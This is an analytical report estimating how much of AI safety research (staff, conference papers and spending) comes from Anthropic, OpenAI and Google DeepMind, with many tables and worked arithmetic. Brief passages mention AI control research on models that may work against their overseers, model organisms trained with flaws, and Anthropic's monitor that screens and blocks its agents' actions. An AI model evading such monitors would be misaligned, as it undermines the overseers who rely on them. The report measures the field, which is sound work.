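The 41% compares a broad count of lab staff with a narrower count of staff elsewhere. Glass.ai's 373 includes security and wellbeing staff at the labs, but McAleese's 530 leaves out nearly everyone who does those jobs elsewhere. Glass.ai's figure is also a headcount from March 2026, while McAleese's is in full-time equivalents from September 2025.

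The count for outside organisations is probably too low, even for narrow research. One reader of McAleese's count thought he was missing 50% to 100% of the field. The table applies that correction only to the outside organisations, then varies the labs' number.

| Labs | Outside | Labs' share (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (McAleese) | 530 | 15% |
| 373 (Glass.ai) | 530 | 41% |
| 373 | 795 (50% more) | 32% |
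| 373 | 1,060 (twice as many) | 26% |
| 187 (half of Glass.ai's count) | 530 | 26% |
| 187 | 1,060 | 15% |
| 746 (twice Glass.ai's count) | 530 | 58% |
| 746 | 1,060 | 41% |

A reasonable guess is that half of the people Glass.ai counted were doing narrow research. The guess is based on Anthropic, where McAleese's figure, adjusted for growth, would be about half of Glass.ai's. If McAleese's original figure for Anthropic was too low, more than half of the 119 were doing narrow research.

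The rows with 746 double Glass.ai's count because the labs say it is too low. If the labs did have that many safety staff, and the outside count was right, they would employ more than half the field. That would hold for narrow research only if Glass.ai missed many people despite its broad search, most of the labs' safety staff do narrow work, and McAleese missed hardly anyone outside the labs. The last condition is the hardest to accept, because many university researchers don't call their work AI safety.

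To calculate the wide share consistently, someone would also have to count security, abuse prevention and wellbeing staff outside the labs. If the total outside the labs came to about 2,200 people, including McAleese's 530, the labs' share would fall back to 15%. That doesn't seem like many people for the whole world, since every large software company that offers a chatbot needs some staff to stop it from doing harm. 80,000 Hours' guess of a few thousand people covers only those who focus on the most important risks, but even that would put the labs' share at about 12% if it means 3,000 and includes all 373 lab staff. We therefore think 41% is too high under either definition, though a share in the twenties is quite possible under the narrow one.

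## How much of the published safety research comes from the labs?

We calculate that at most about 10% of the AI safety papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, have an author from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The labs led far fewer. In McAleese's list, 15% of technical safety researchers work at the labs, so the labs' share of papers appears to be even smaller than their share of researchers.

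Papers are easier to count than people, because most papers list their authors' employers on the first page. But the labs publish much of their safety work outside conferences, and they don't publish some of it at all.

### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The conference figures come from the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public database. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) reports its method and results. The tracker's makers collected all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026 and used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort them by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (frontier models and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

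That class is close to the narrow definition of safety research. Its largest topics are interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). The Tracker concedes that some papers have only a vague connection to realistic risks, and reports that language models were poor at judging this.

*Whose Safety?* offers a check on the trend. Its corpus runs from 2020 to 2025 and covers the same three conferences plus seven others.

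| Year | Safety papers in the Tracker | Share of accepted papers, Tracker | Share at the ten conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | |

*Whose Safety?* used a stricter procedure than the Tracker. A first screen kept 3,172 possible safety papers, and a second reading removed the 31% in which safety was only a side note. The Tracker has no second reading, but the shares in the two series are very close, so its safety category is probably only slightly too broad, if at all.

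Both projects relied on DeepSeek models, though, so they could share the same mistakes. To check for this, *Whose Safety?* also ran samples through Gemma, a model from another family. The two models agreed on whether safety was central enough in 85% of papers, but most papers passed, so they would have agreed often even by chance. Where they disagreed, one of the human authors agreed with the DeepSeek model in 29 of 34 cases.

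### Who gets credit for a paper

To identify who was behind the safety papers, the Tracker's makers listed safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and searched for those names in each paper's opening pages and acknowledgements. A language model classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. It then picked a primary organisation for each paper, the one presumed to have led the work.

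Papers often have authors from several places, so the labs' share depends on how the counter divides the credit. Here are three invented papers.

| Paper | Authors | Authors from a lab | Led by | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | university | 20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | lab | 200 |
| C | 3 | 0 | university | 10 |

Under an any-affiliation count, the lab gets A and B, or 67% of the papers. Under primary attribution, it gets only B, or 33%. Dividing each paper equally among its authors gives the lab a fifth of A and all of B, or 40%. Weighting these shares by citations gives the lab 4 of A's citations and all 200 of B's, or 89% of the 230 total.

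The Tracker reports the first two kinds of count. By any affiliation, Google DeepMind has 107 safety papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. These add up to 232, but a paper with authors from two labs is counted for both. The Tracker's makers could not retrieve 45 of the 2,328 safety papers, which leaves 2,283. The three labs' share of those is between 4.7%, which is DeepMind's share alone, and 10.2% (our arithmetic). Competitors probably don't write many papers together, so the true figure is likely near the top of that range.

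The search also missed about 10% of affiliations, by its makers' own estimate. Correcting for that would raise the ceiling to 11.3%.

Google DeepMind led 42 papers (about 2%) by primary attribution, behind only MATS with 48 and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46. Since DeepMind ranked third, OpenAI and Anthropic led at most 42 each, so the three labs together led at most 126 papers, or 5.5% (our arithmetic).

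Primary attribution is somewhat unfair to the labs, because the Tracker applies a stricter rule to companies than to everyone else. It credits a company with a paper only if the company's own authors led the work. It credited Mila with some papers that Mila's members had only co-authored or mentored, and the Tracker's makers say that the labs' shares would rise significantly under the same treatment. It credits MATS with a paper even if MATS appears only in the acknowledgements. Lab staff mentor a good deal of research led from outside the labs, so the labs paid for some of the staff time behind the MATS total.

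The any-affiliation count overstates the labs' share of the work, since a paper with one DeepMind author and nine university authors counts as a full DeepMind paper. If DeepMind's staff did half of the work on each paper they appeared on, their contribution would equal about 54 papers, or 2.3% of the total.

### Who writes the rest

About 600 of the safety papers have a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the Tracker's list. Some are linked only through funding, and 120 papers credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, more than have a DeepMind author. The labs' 232 papers are at most 39% of the 600 (our arithmetic). Their share falls to about 10% of all the safety papers only because the total includes nearly 1,700 papers with no known link to the organised safety field.

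The number of safety papers with a link to a tracked organisation or funder rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, but their share fell from 5 of 9 to 150 of 954. Nine papers are too few for a useful comparison, so we combined all the years before 2026. About 450 of those 1,329 papers had a link, or 34%, against 16% in 2026 (our arithmetic). The Tracker describes the decline as slight, but the share fell by more than half.

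The list itself may explain part of this, because it could be missing newer safety groups, whose papers would look unconnected. But the number of linked papers has also been growing, and the Tracker's makers attribute most of the field's growth to researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Even if every linked paper in 2026 had a lab author, the labs' share that year would be at most 16%, not counting affiliations that the search missed.

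These papers support the Center for Human-Compatible AI's complaint that McAleese's list of organisations misses a lot of university research, but they don't show how many researchers he missed. A doctoral student might write one paper on jailbreaks and three on something unrelated, and the Tracker counts the jailbreak paper the same as one by a full-time safety researcher. Although 84% of the papers have no link, that doesn't mean 84% of the hours were worked outside the organisations McAleese counted.

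### What the conferences leave out

According to the Tracker, much safety research never reaches the main conferences, including workshop papers, preprints (posted online without waiting for peer review), technical reports and blog posts. These conferences also accept only 20% to 30% of submissions. The Tracker presents its results as a measure of how safety fits into machine learning research, not as a study of the whole safety field.

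Every research group has work of this kind, but the labs probably have more of it for their size. University researchers need conference papers to get a job, while lab researchers can just post a finding on the company's website. Anthropic has a separate site for alignment research. Its posts include results from tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models, and a replication of a "model organism", a model trained to have a flaw so that researchers can practise finding it. Only 5 of the Tracker's 2,328 papers are mainly about model organisms, and only 9 are about control, the study of how to use a model that may be working against its overseers.

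Counts of conference papers also leave out system cards, which labs publish with each major model to report what their tests found, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Much of the labs' testing work appears only in these cards.

Adding preprints to the count would be difficult. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints in general, had to label many papers' affiliations as unknown. A hand check of a sample showed that a good number of these papers were joint work by academics and companies. An automatic count would therefore miss some lab papers, even though the study also found that academics and companies write together much less often than chance would predict.

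Searching the companies' websites can also miss papers. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, by the think tank IAPS, combined such a search with title keywords, but a reader who knew the subject said it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability.

The safety research that labs keep entirely to themselves is the hardest to estimate. It could include tests on unreleased models, methods that a competitor could copy, and results that would embarrass the company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, and that the most capable systems are the least transparent. This doesn't prove that labs also withhold safety research, which they have a reason to publish because it is often good publicity.

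The conference count includes at most 232 papers from the labs and at least 2,051 from everyone else. If it includes all outside research, the labs' total output would need to be about three times their conference count to make up a quarter of all safety research, and almost nine times to make up half (our arithmetic). If the outside total is also twice its conference count, both multiples double. A factor of three seems quite possible for a company that publishes mostly on its own site, but a factor of nine is hard to believe, at least for work that takes as much effort as a conference paper.

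### Safety's share of what each lab publishes

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, posted in January 2026, analyzes posts and papers from the labs' own websites. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. The author used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to estimate from each title alone the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded to one, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

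OpenAI's safety share was rising and looked much better than its reputation would suggest. Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, though much of its output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's had fallen steadily, which surprised the author, who concluded that its reputation as the safety company was mostly left over from 2023. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so their ranking is less certain than the trends.

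None of these figures measures the labs' share of the field, because the analysis divides each lab's safety publications by that lab's total publications. Safety can become a smaller share of a lab's output while the lab's share of the field grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab publishes 40 safety posts and 10 others in one year, then 60 safety posts and 90 others in the next. Safety falls from 80% of its output to 40%, even though the lab publishes 50% more safety posts. If safety output elsewhere stays the same, the lab's share of the field rises.

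Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. The author acknowledges that the company's safety work may not have shrunk, and that the people behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may have started publishing more.

Another reader objected that the search didn't cover Anthropic's alignment site, the only place many of its safety posts appear, and listed more than a dozen that were missing. The sample had 86 posts, so that many omissions could easily change the trend, particularly since several are recent. The author accepted the point and said a second version would be needed.

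The other objection was that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to Gemini, such as biology. Labs rarely publish the research that makes their best language models more capable, because competitors would use it, but they readily publish other science. A lab with a large science division therefore looks less focused on safety than one without. The reader thought it more useful to ask how much of a lab's work on frontier language models is about safety, but didn't think public data could answer that.

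The author had expected a lab's successful results to become public within about six months, and asked whether only private data would do. The reader said yes. The reader is more convincing here, because the commercial reason for secrecy doesn't end after six months. Safety work isn't always published either. Safety researchers the author knows at DeepMind reported more difficulty getting permission to publish.

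The analysis recommends the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* as a more thorough source for comparing labs. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, one of which was technical safety research. That indicator is one of four in the section on existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The grades measure companies against a standard of what they ought to do, so they can't be converted into a share of the world's research.

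### Counting citations

Labs account for a much larger share of the research when the count gives more weight to papers that other researchers use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so the team took Anthropic's and some of OpenAI's from the companies' websites, including research blog posts but not system cards.

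They split the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half of its citations. The results for all generative AI research were as follows.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (with the rest of Google) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
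| Microsoft and Meta | 433 | 24,557 | 57 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The five companies wrote 30% of these papers and received 60% of the citations. The three main labs alone wrote 21% of the papers and received 48% of the citations (our arithmetic).

The pattern also holds for safety. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. When credit for each paper is divided among its authors, the companies account for 255 papers and the universities for 438, so the companies' share of the combined total is 37% (our arithmetic). The companies' lead in citations was even greater than in generative AI as a whole. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more safety citations than any of the six universities.

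The definition of safety research here is wider than the Tracker's and includes bias, privacy and the effects of products on their users. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), calls the same 1,178 papers "risk and reliability" research, which is probably a better name.

These percentages are shares of the output of eleven institutions, not of the whole field, because the comparison leaves out every other university and all the nonprofits and government institutes. If the omitted institutions had produced three times as much safety research as the six universities, the companies' share would fall from 37% to 13%. If the same were true of generative AI research in general, and the omitted papers were cited as often as the universities' papers, the companies' share of citations would fall from 60% to 28% (our arithmetic). That is still about three times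 their share of the papers.

Topic popularity does not fully explain why company papers are cited more. After adjusting for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the 1% most cited.

That doesn't make company papers 4.5 times as useful for safety. People cite a paper because it introduced a model they use, its method became standard, or everyone else cites it. The best example is OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions. It is an alignment paper, but it also described how to turn a raw language model into a product that people would pay for, and many of its citations surely come from researchers interested in the second part. It had about 13,000 citations, more than all of MIT's papers in the table combined, but Strauss and colleagues had only an earlier version with no citations attached. Including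 those citations would raise the three labs' share from 48% to 51% (our arithmetic).

With a few papers this large in the data, the results depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a much broader definition of safety and found about 45,000 articles published between 2018 and 2023. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. Among the 10% most cited articles from each year, Carnegie Mellon moved into first place.

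That looks like the opposite of what Strauss and colleagues found, and the broader definition may account for some of the difference. A top-10% count also treats a paper with 13,000 citations the same as one that barely qualifies, so a few famous papers can't do much to raise a company's count. The labs' lead in citations is probably due in good part to such papers, and much less to the typical paper that their safety staff write.

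## How much do the labs spend on safety research?

The three main labs together probably spend at least several hundred million dollars a year on safety research, and they seem to spend more of it on computing than on pay. No lab we know of publishes its safety spending in dollars. The only public estimate we know of that shows its calculation is McAleese's from 2023, which is $32 million a year for four companies. It was made two years before the headcount in which 15% of technical researchers worked at the labs.

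### McAleese's $32 million

McAleese estimated what it would cost to fund the companies' safety teams if they were nonprofits like Redwood Research or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each company, he multiplied the size of the safety team by the typical salary, then doubled the result.

| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
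| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6m–$15m |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9m–$20m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2m–$32m |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2m–$5.5m |

He put these ranges into Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, and got $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This range is narrower than the $12 million to $73 million he would have got by adding up the low ends and the high ends, because all four companies are unlikely to be at the same end at once.

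Conjecture is a start-up, not a frontier lab. Leaving it out changes the total little, because the other three companies account for about 90% of it (our arithmetic, using the midpoint of each staff range).

The doubling covers what an employer pays on top of salaries. McAleese put payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits at about 30% of gross salary, and offices, travel, events and computing add more. To estimate the total, he looked at the tax returns of two nonprofits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages and Redwood's were 3.3 times, so he chose two as a rule of thumb.

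This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only two organisations, and one ratio is twice the other. Using MIRI's ratio for every company would lower the estimate to about $26 million, and using Redwood's would raise it to $53 million (our arithmetic). Redwood's ratio is probably closer to a lab's, since Redwood runs experiments on language models and much of MIRI's work was theoretical.

(The rule isn't applied quite evenly in the table. Twice Anthropic's $360,000 is $720,000, but the cost per person there is $600,000. Correcting this would add about $3 million to the total.)

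In January 2025 McAleese updated his figures for grants from foundations and other funders, but he left his estimate of company spending at $32 million. That estimate therefore describes the labs as they were in 2023, when he put Anthropic's staff at 164, compared with 5,300 in September 2026. When he made the estimate, he thought it was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI would spend far more on computing than Redwood does.

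### The same sum with current numbers

We can take the number of staff from either McAleese's 2025 list of 90 full-time equivalents, which is close to a narrow count, or Glass.ai's wide count of 373 people.

Pay is harder to estimate. For our low estimate, we kept the $600,000 per person that McAleese used for OpenAI and Anthropic, which is double a $300,000 salary. That figure reflects 2023 pay, and competition for researchers has probably raised pay since then.

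We based our high estimate on Anthropic's accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that another $1.5 billion was for the settlement of Bartz, a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. That leaves $3.82 billion for everything else.

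Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024. It averaged about 1,600 employees during 2025 if it grew by a constant percentage each month, or about 2,200 if it grew by a constant number. We divided $3.82 billion by these averages to get $1.7 million to $2.4 million per employee. We rounded this to $2 million, which is twice a $1 million salary.

| Safety staff | At $600,000 each | At $2 million each |
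|---|---|---|
| 90 (McAleese) | $54m | $180m |
| 187 (half of Glass.ai's count) | $112m | $374m |
| 373 (Glass.ai) | $224m | $746m |

By our arithmetic, the result is between $54 million and $746 million a year. Even the lowest figure is at the top of McAleese's original range.

The number of staff appears to add slightly more uncertainty to the spending estimate than the cost per person does. Staff estimates range from 90 to 373, a factor of about four, while the cost per person ranges from $600,000 to $2 million, a factor of a little over three. For safety research in the narrow sense, though, we think the number of staff is more likely to be between 90 and 187, which would make cost per person the larger source of uncertainty.

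The $2 million figure could be too low, because it averages over the whole company and a researcher probably earns more than the average employee. It could also be too high, because it includes advertising, lawyers' fees and anything else Anthropic bought that wasn't computing, much of which has nothing to do with the safety team. We also applied it to all the labs, although in McAleese's table Google DeepMind pays a little over half as much as Anthropic.

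The same calculation gives a much higher cost per employee for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's costs other than computing were $8.03 billion in those six months, or about $4 million to $5 million per employee at an annual rate (our arithmetic). At $4.5 million each, 90 people would cost $405 million and 373 would cost $1.7 billion. We wouldn't use this figure for a safety researcher, because we don't know how much of the increase was pay, and many other costs must have grown at a company whose revenue rose 14-fold in a year. But it suggests that $2 million isn't too high for an upper figure.

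### What Anthropic discloses

In September 2026, Reuters obtained a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the most obvious place to look for a safety budget because it has to show investors where the company's money goes. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' reporting, notes that the company did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

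The omission isn't very surprising, since a large safety budget might worry some investors and a small one would embarrass Anthropic, which says safety is its purpose. Mowshowitz, who read the public version closely, thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

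To turn the 6% into dollars, we need to know how much Anthropic spends on computing for research. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, but that includes the cost of running Claude for customers. The table shows how much Anthropic would have spent on safety research if research made up 30%, 50% or 70% of that total.

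| Research's part of the computing bill (assumed) | Safety computing, first half of 2026 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $161m | $322m |
| 50% | $268m | $537m |
| 70% | $376m | $751m |

These amounts (our arithmetic) are for Anthropic alone. Using Glass.ai's figure of 119 safety staff at the company, staff would cost $238 million a year at $2 million each. Safety computing would cost more than that if research took more than 22% of the computing bill. Using McAleese's figure of 40 people, at $600,000 each, staff would cost $24 million, and safety computing would cost more if research took just over 2% of the bill.

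So a model based on salaries probably misses more than half of the spending. If research takes half of Anthropic's computing bill, the company spends about $4.5 million a year on computing for each of the 119 people. Adding $2 million for the person gives $6.5 million, or 6.5 times a salary of $1 million. Redwood's ratio was 3.3, and McAleese used 2.

By our arithmetic, safety staff and computing together would cost Anthropic between about $350 million and $990 million a year, or 1% to 3% of its operating costs. Adding Anthropic's computing to the staff range for all the labs, $54 million to $746 million, gives a total of roughly $375 million to $1.5 billion. This total does not include any computing at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

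The 6% figure needs some caution. It covers a single week, 13 to 20 July according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, and the amount of computing used for research varies from week to week. If Anthropic was training a large new model that week, safety's share would look unusually small. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, and nobody outside the company has checked it. The company says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor these measurements.

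Anthropic's definition of safety may be wider than the narrow one, too. But when computing advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, so it called its figure conservative.

### OpenAI's 20%

The best-known figure for a lab's safety spending comes from OpenAI, which promised in 2023 to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI set up the team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

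OpenAI never gave its safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised, according to people familiar with the team's work cited in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. In Quartz's summary of Kahn's report, these sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and that its allocation never came close to 20%. In April 2026 Tech Brew, citing a New Yorker investigation, reported that the team had received around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. OpenAI had closed the team by then.

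One of Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI never made clear how it would allocate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, or 5% a year for four years. It is also unclear whether the percentage applied to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 or to what it had in each later year, which makes a large difference for a company that is growing quickly.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled it every year. (Anthropic's spending on computing roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, so this isn't far-fetched.)

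| Year | Total units | 20% of that year's total | 20 units a year | 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 (20% of total) | 5 (5%) |
| 2 | 300 | 60 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| 3 | 900 | 180 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 540 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 800 | 80 | 20 |

Under the least generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team only 0.5% of its computing power over the four years. The most generous reading would have required 40 times as much.

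OpenAI probably didn't keep even the least generous version of its promise. That version would have given the team 5% in its first year, well above the reported 1% to 2%, and the team lasted less than a year. If the New Yorker's percentages refer to a total that had already tripled, they would be about right for 5 units a year. But that doesn't fit well with the rejected requests, and old chips provide less computing power than their share of all chips would suggest.

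All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the 1% to 2% figure is third-hand. Still, according to all the reports, the team got far less than most people would have understood from the announcement. We therefore wouldn't use an announced percentage to estimate spending. Anthropic's 6% has its faults, but it describes computing power that the company had already used.

Anthropic's 6% is the share of its research computing that goes to all its safety work, while OpenAI's 1% to 2% is what one team received, apparently out of all the company's computing. Other people at OpenAI were also working on safety. Because of these differences, the figures don't show that Anthropic devotes three to six times as large a share of its computing to safety as OpenAI did.

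A small percentage of a lab's computing can still be a lot of money. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of audited accounts that OpenAI hasn't filed publicly. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. If we treat the whole Microsoft payment as computing, 1% of it would be at most about $170 million, and 2% at most about $340 million (our arithmetic). This is a very rough guess, because some of the money may have been for something else and OpenAI's safety computing may have changed completely since it closed the team. But it is several times the top of the range that McAleese's model gave for OpenAI.

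### Stock awards

McAleese's model starts from gross salaries. Lab employees also receive shares in their companies, which for some are worth far more than their salaries.

Anthropic's accounts suggest how large these stock awards could be. The company had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 but an adjusted operating profit of $1,618 million, according to Financial Express. Companies usually leave stock awards out of adjusted profits because they aren't paid in cash. If the whole $2.31 billion difference were stock awards, it would come to between $1.1 million and $1.4 million per employee at an annual rate (our arithmetic). Financial Express doesn't list the adjustments, and some could be for other things, so this range is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

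Our high figure of $2 million per person should already include the stock awards that Anthropic recorded as a cost in 2025. The low figure of $600,000 includes no stock awards.

An award's cost to the company also differs from what the employee ends up with. Suppose a researcher received shares worth $500,000 in May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If the company reached the $2 trillion valuation that Reuters reported it might seek, those shares would be worth about $1 million. Anthropic would normally still record a cost of $500,000, and its existing shareholders would have given up the rest by owning a smaller part of the company.

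We would use the recorded cost to measure how much a lab spends on safety research. Otherwise a rise in the share price would look like an increase in safety spending, even if nobody did any more research. The larger amount, which reflects the higher share price, is useful for working out what a nonprofit would have to offer to hire the same person.

### Costs shared with products

A good deal of what labs spend on safety also serves other purposes. For example, Anthropic screens every action its internal AI agents take before they carry it out. Soni reported that in August 2026 the company screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 by our calculation. Studying how to build such a monitor is safety research, but running it daily is closer to security, and if the company later sold it to customers, it would also be a product.

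Here is an invented example. A lab spends $5 million developing a monitor and $15 million a year running it on customers' requests. The researchers who built it also use records of those requests to study how models misbehave. There are at least three ways to count the $20 million:

- Count only the $5 million, because customers would need the running service whether or not anyone studied the records.
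- Count the $5 million and half of the rest, or $12.5 million, because the service has two uses.
- Count all $20 million, because without the monitor there would be no research.

For safety research in the narrow sense, we prefer the first rule, which counts what the lab would save if it stopped doing the research and kept selling the product. But this rule gives a low estimate for labs that design research and products together, and labs can fairly object to any outside estimate that ignores this.

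The same problem affects computing. Anthropic counts research as capabilities work if it serves safety and capabilities equally. If such research took another 10% of Anthropic's research computing, the safety share would be 6% under this rule, 11% if the shared work were divided equally, and 16% if all of it counted as safety. Anthropic's figures don't show how much shared work there was, so we can't say how much a different rule would change the 6%.

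AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing for safety, with outside auditors checking the allocation. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from that computing, with limited exceptions. They would have little reason to use it to make their models more capable, since competitors would see the results. The auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide whether each project was really about safety.

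This would give outsiders a measured amount of computing for each lab, but it would miss any safety research that a lab did outside the minimum and didn't publish. A lab could also use the allocation for harmless work that it was happy to publish but that had little to do with safety.

Labs also sometimes delay models for safety, which can cost them revenue. Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express's report on the public filing. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A delay that reduced a quarter's revenue by 1% would therefore cost $168 million, about as much as employing 84 safety researchers for a year at $2 million each (our arithmetic). We don't count delays as research spending, because a company can delay a model without learning anything, but they mean that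 research spending may understate how much a lab is willing to sacrifice for safety.

### When AI agents do the research

McAleese's model assumes that a lab has to hire people to do more safety research, which is becoming less true. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents mitigated ten alignment failures. Such work uses computing power and perhaps some of a supervisor's time, but it doesn't increase headcount.

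Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of ten people costs $20 million a year and uses $5 million of computing to complete ten projects. The next year, the same ten people direct AI agents, which use $60 million of computing to complete 40 projects. Total spending has risen from $25 million to $80 million and the team has done four times as much research, but a model based on staff would estimate spending at $20 million in both years.

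Soni reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, though none of the work measured was fully autonomous. If safety's share of the agents was the same as its share of research computing in July, about 1,800 agents would have been working on safety, 15 times the 119 people whom Glass.ai counted (our arithmetic).

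We would count the money labs spend on agents, since a lab that could spend $2 million on another researcher can now spend it on agents instead. We wouldn't add the agents to the FTE count, though, because an agent isn't equivalent to a researcher. Some may spend an hour on a task that turns out to be useless, and others may do a week of a person's work overnight.

A better estimate would add the cost of staff to the cost of computing, measured separately. Doubling salaries can still cover offices and benefits, but no fixed multiple of salaries will work for computing if each researcher keeps using more of it. Computing costs also affect comparisons with groups outside the labs, because a university team may be able to use the same AI agents but has to pay the customer price, while a lab pays only what the computing costs it.

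It is less clear how much of this automated work is about safety. Soni reported that safety used 12% of the computing for AI-driven research, twice its 6% share of all research computing. EconoTimes reported the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research computing. If Soni is right, Anthropic is automating its safety research faster than its other research, or at least giving the automated part more computing. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research still used only about an eighth of the company's research computing in July, and the figure doesn't measure safety research. We therefore used only the 6%, on which both agree.

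## How much is spent outside the labs, and how much of that do the labs pay?

By McAleese's count, grant-makers gave about $111 million to AI safety in 2024, and at most $12.9 million of that came from the labs. Adding the $32 million he estimated for work inside the companies, we calculate that the labs did about 22% of the field's work by cost and paid for up to 31%. These percentages exclude governments' own institutes and most university salaries. They also rely on grant records that seem to include well under half of what the largest foundation committed that year.

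### The grants of 2024

McAleese put his table together in January 2025, using grants that funders had published or announced.

| Funder | 2024 grants | Share of total (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6m | 57% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2m | 12% |
| US National Science Foundation | $10.0m | 9% |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9m | 9% |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0m | 4% |
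| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0m | 4% |
| AI Safety Fund | $3.0m | 3% |
| Manifund | $1.5m | 1% |
| Other | $1.0m | 1% |
| Total | $111.2m | |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals. Manifund is a website where donors publicly choose which projects to fund.

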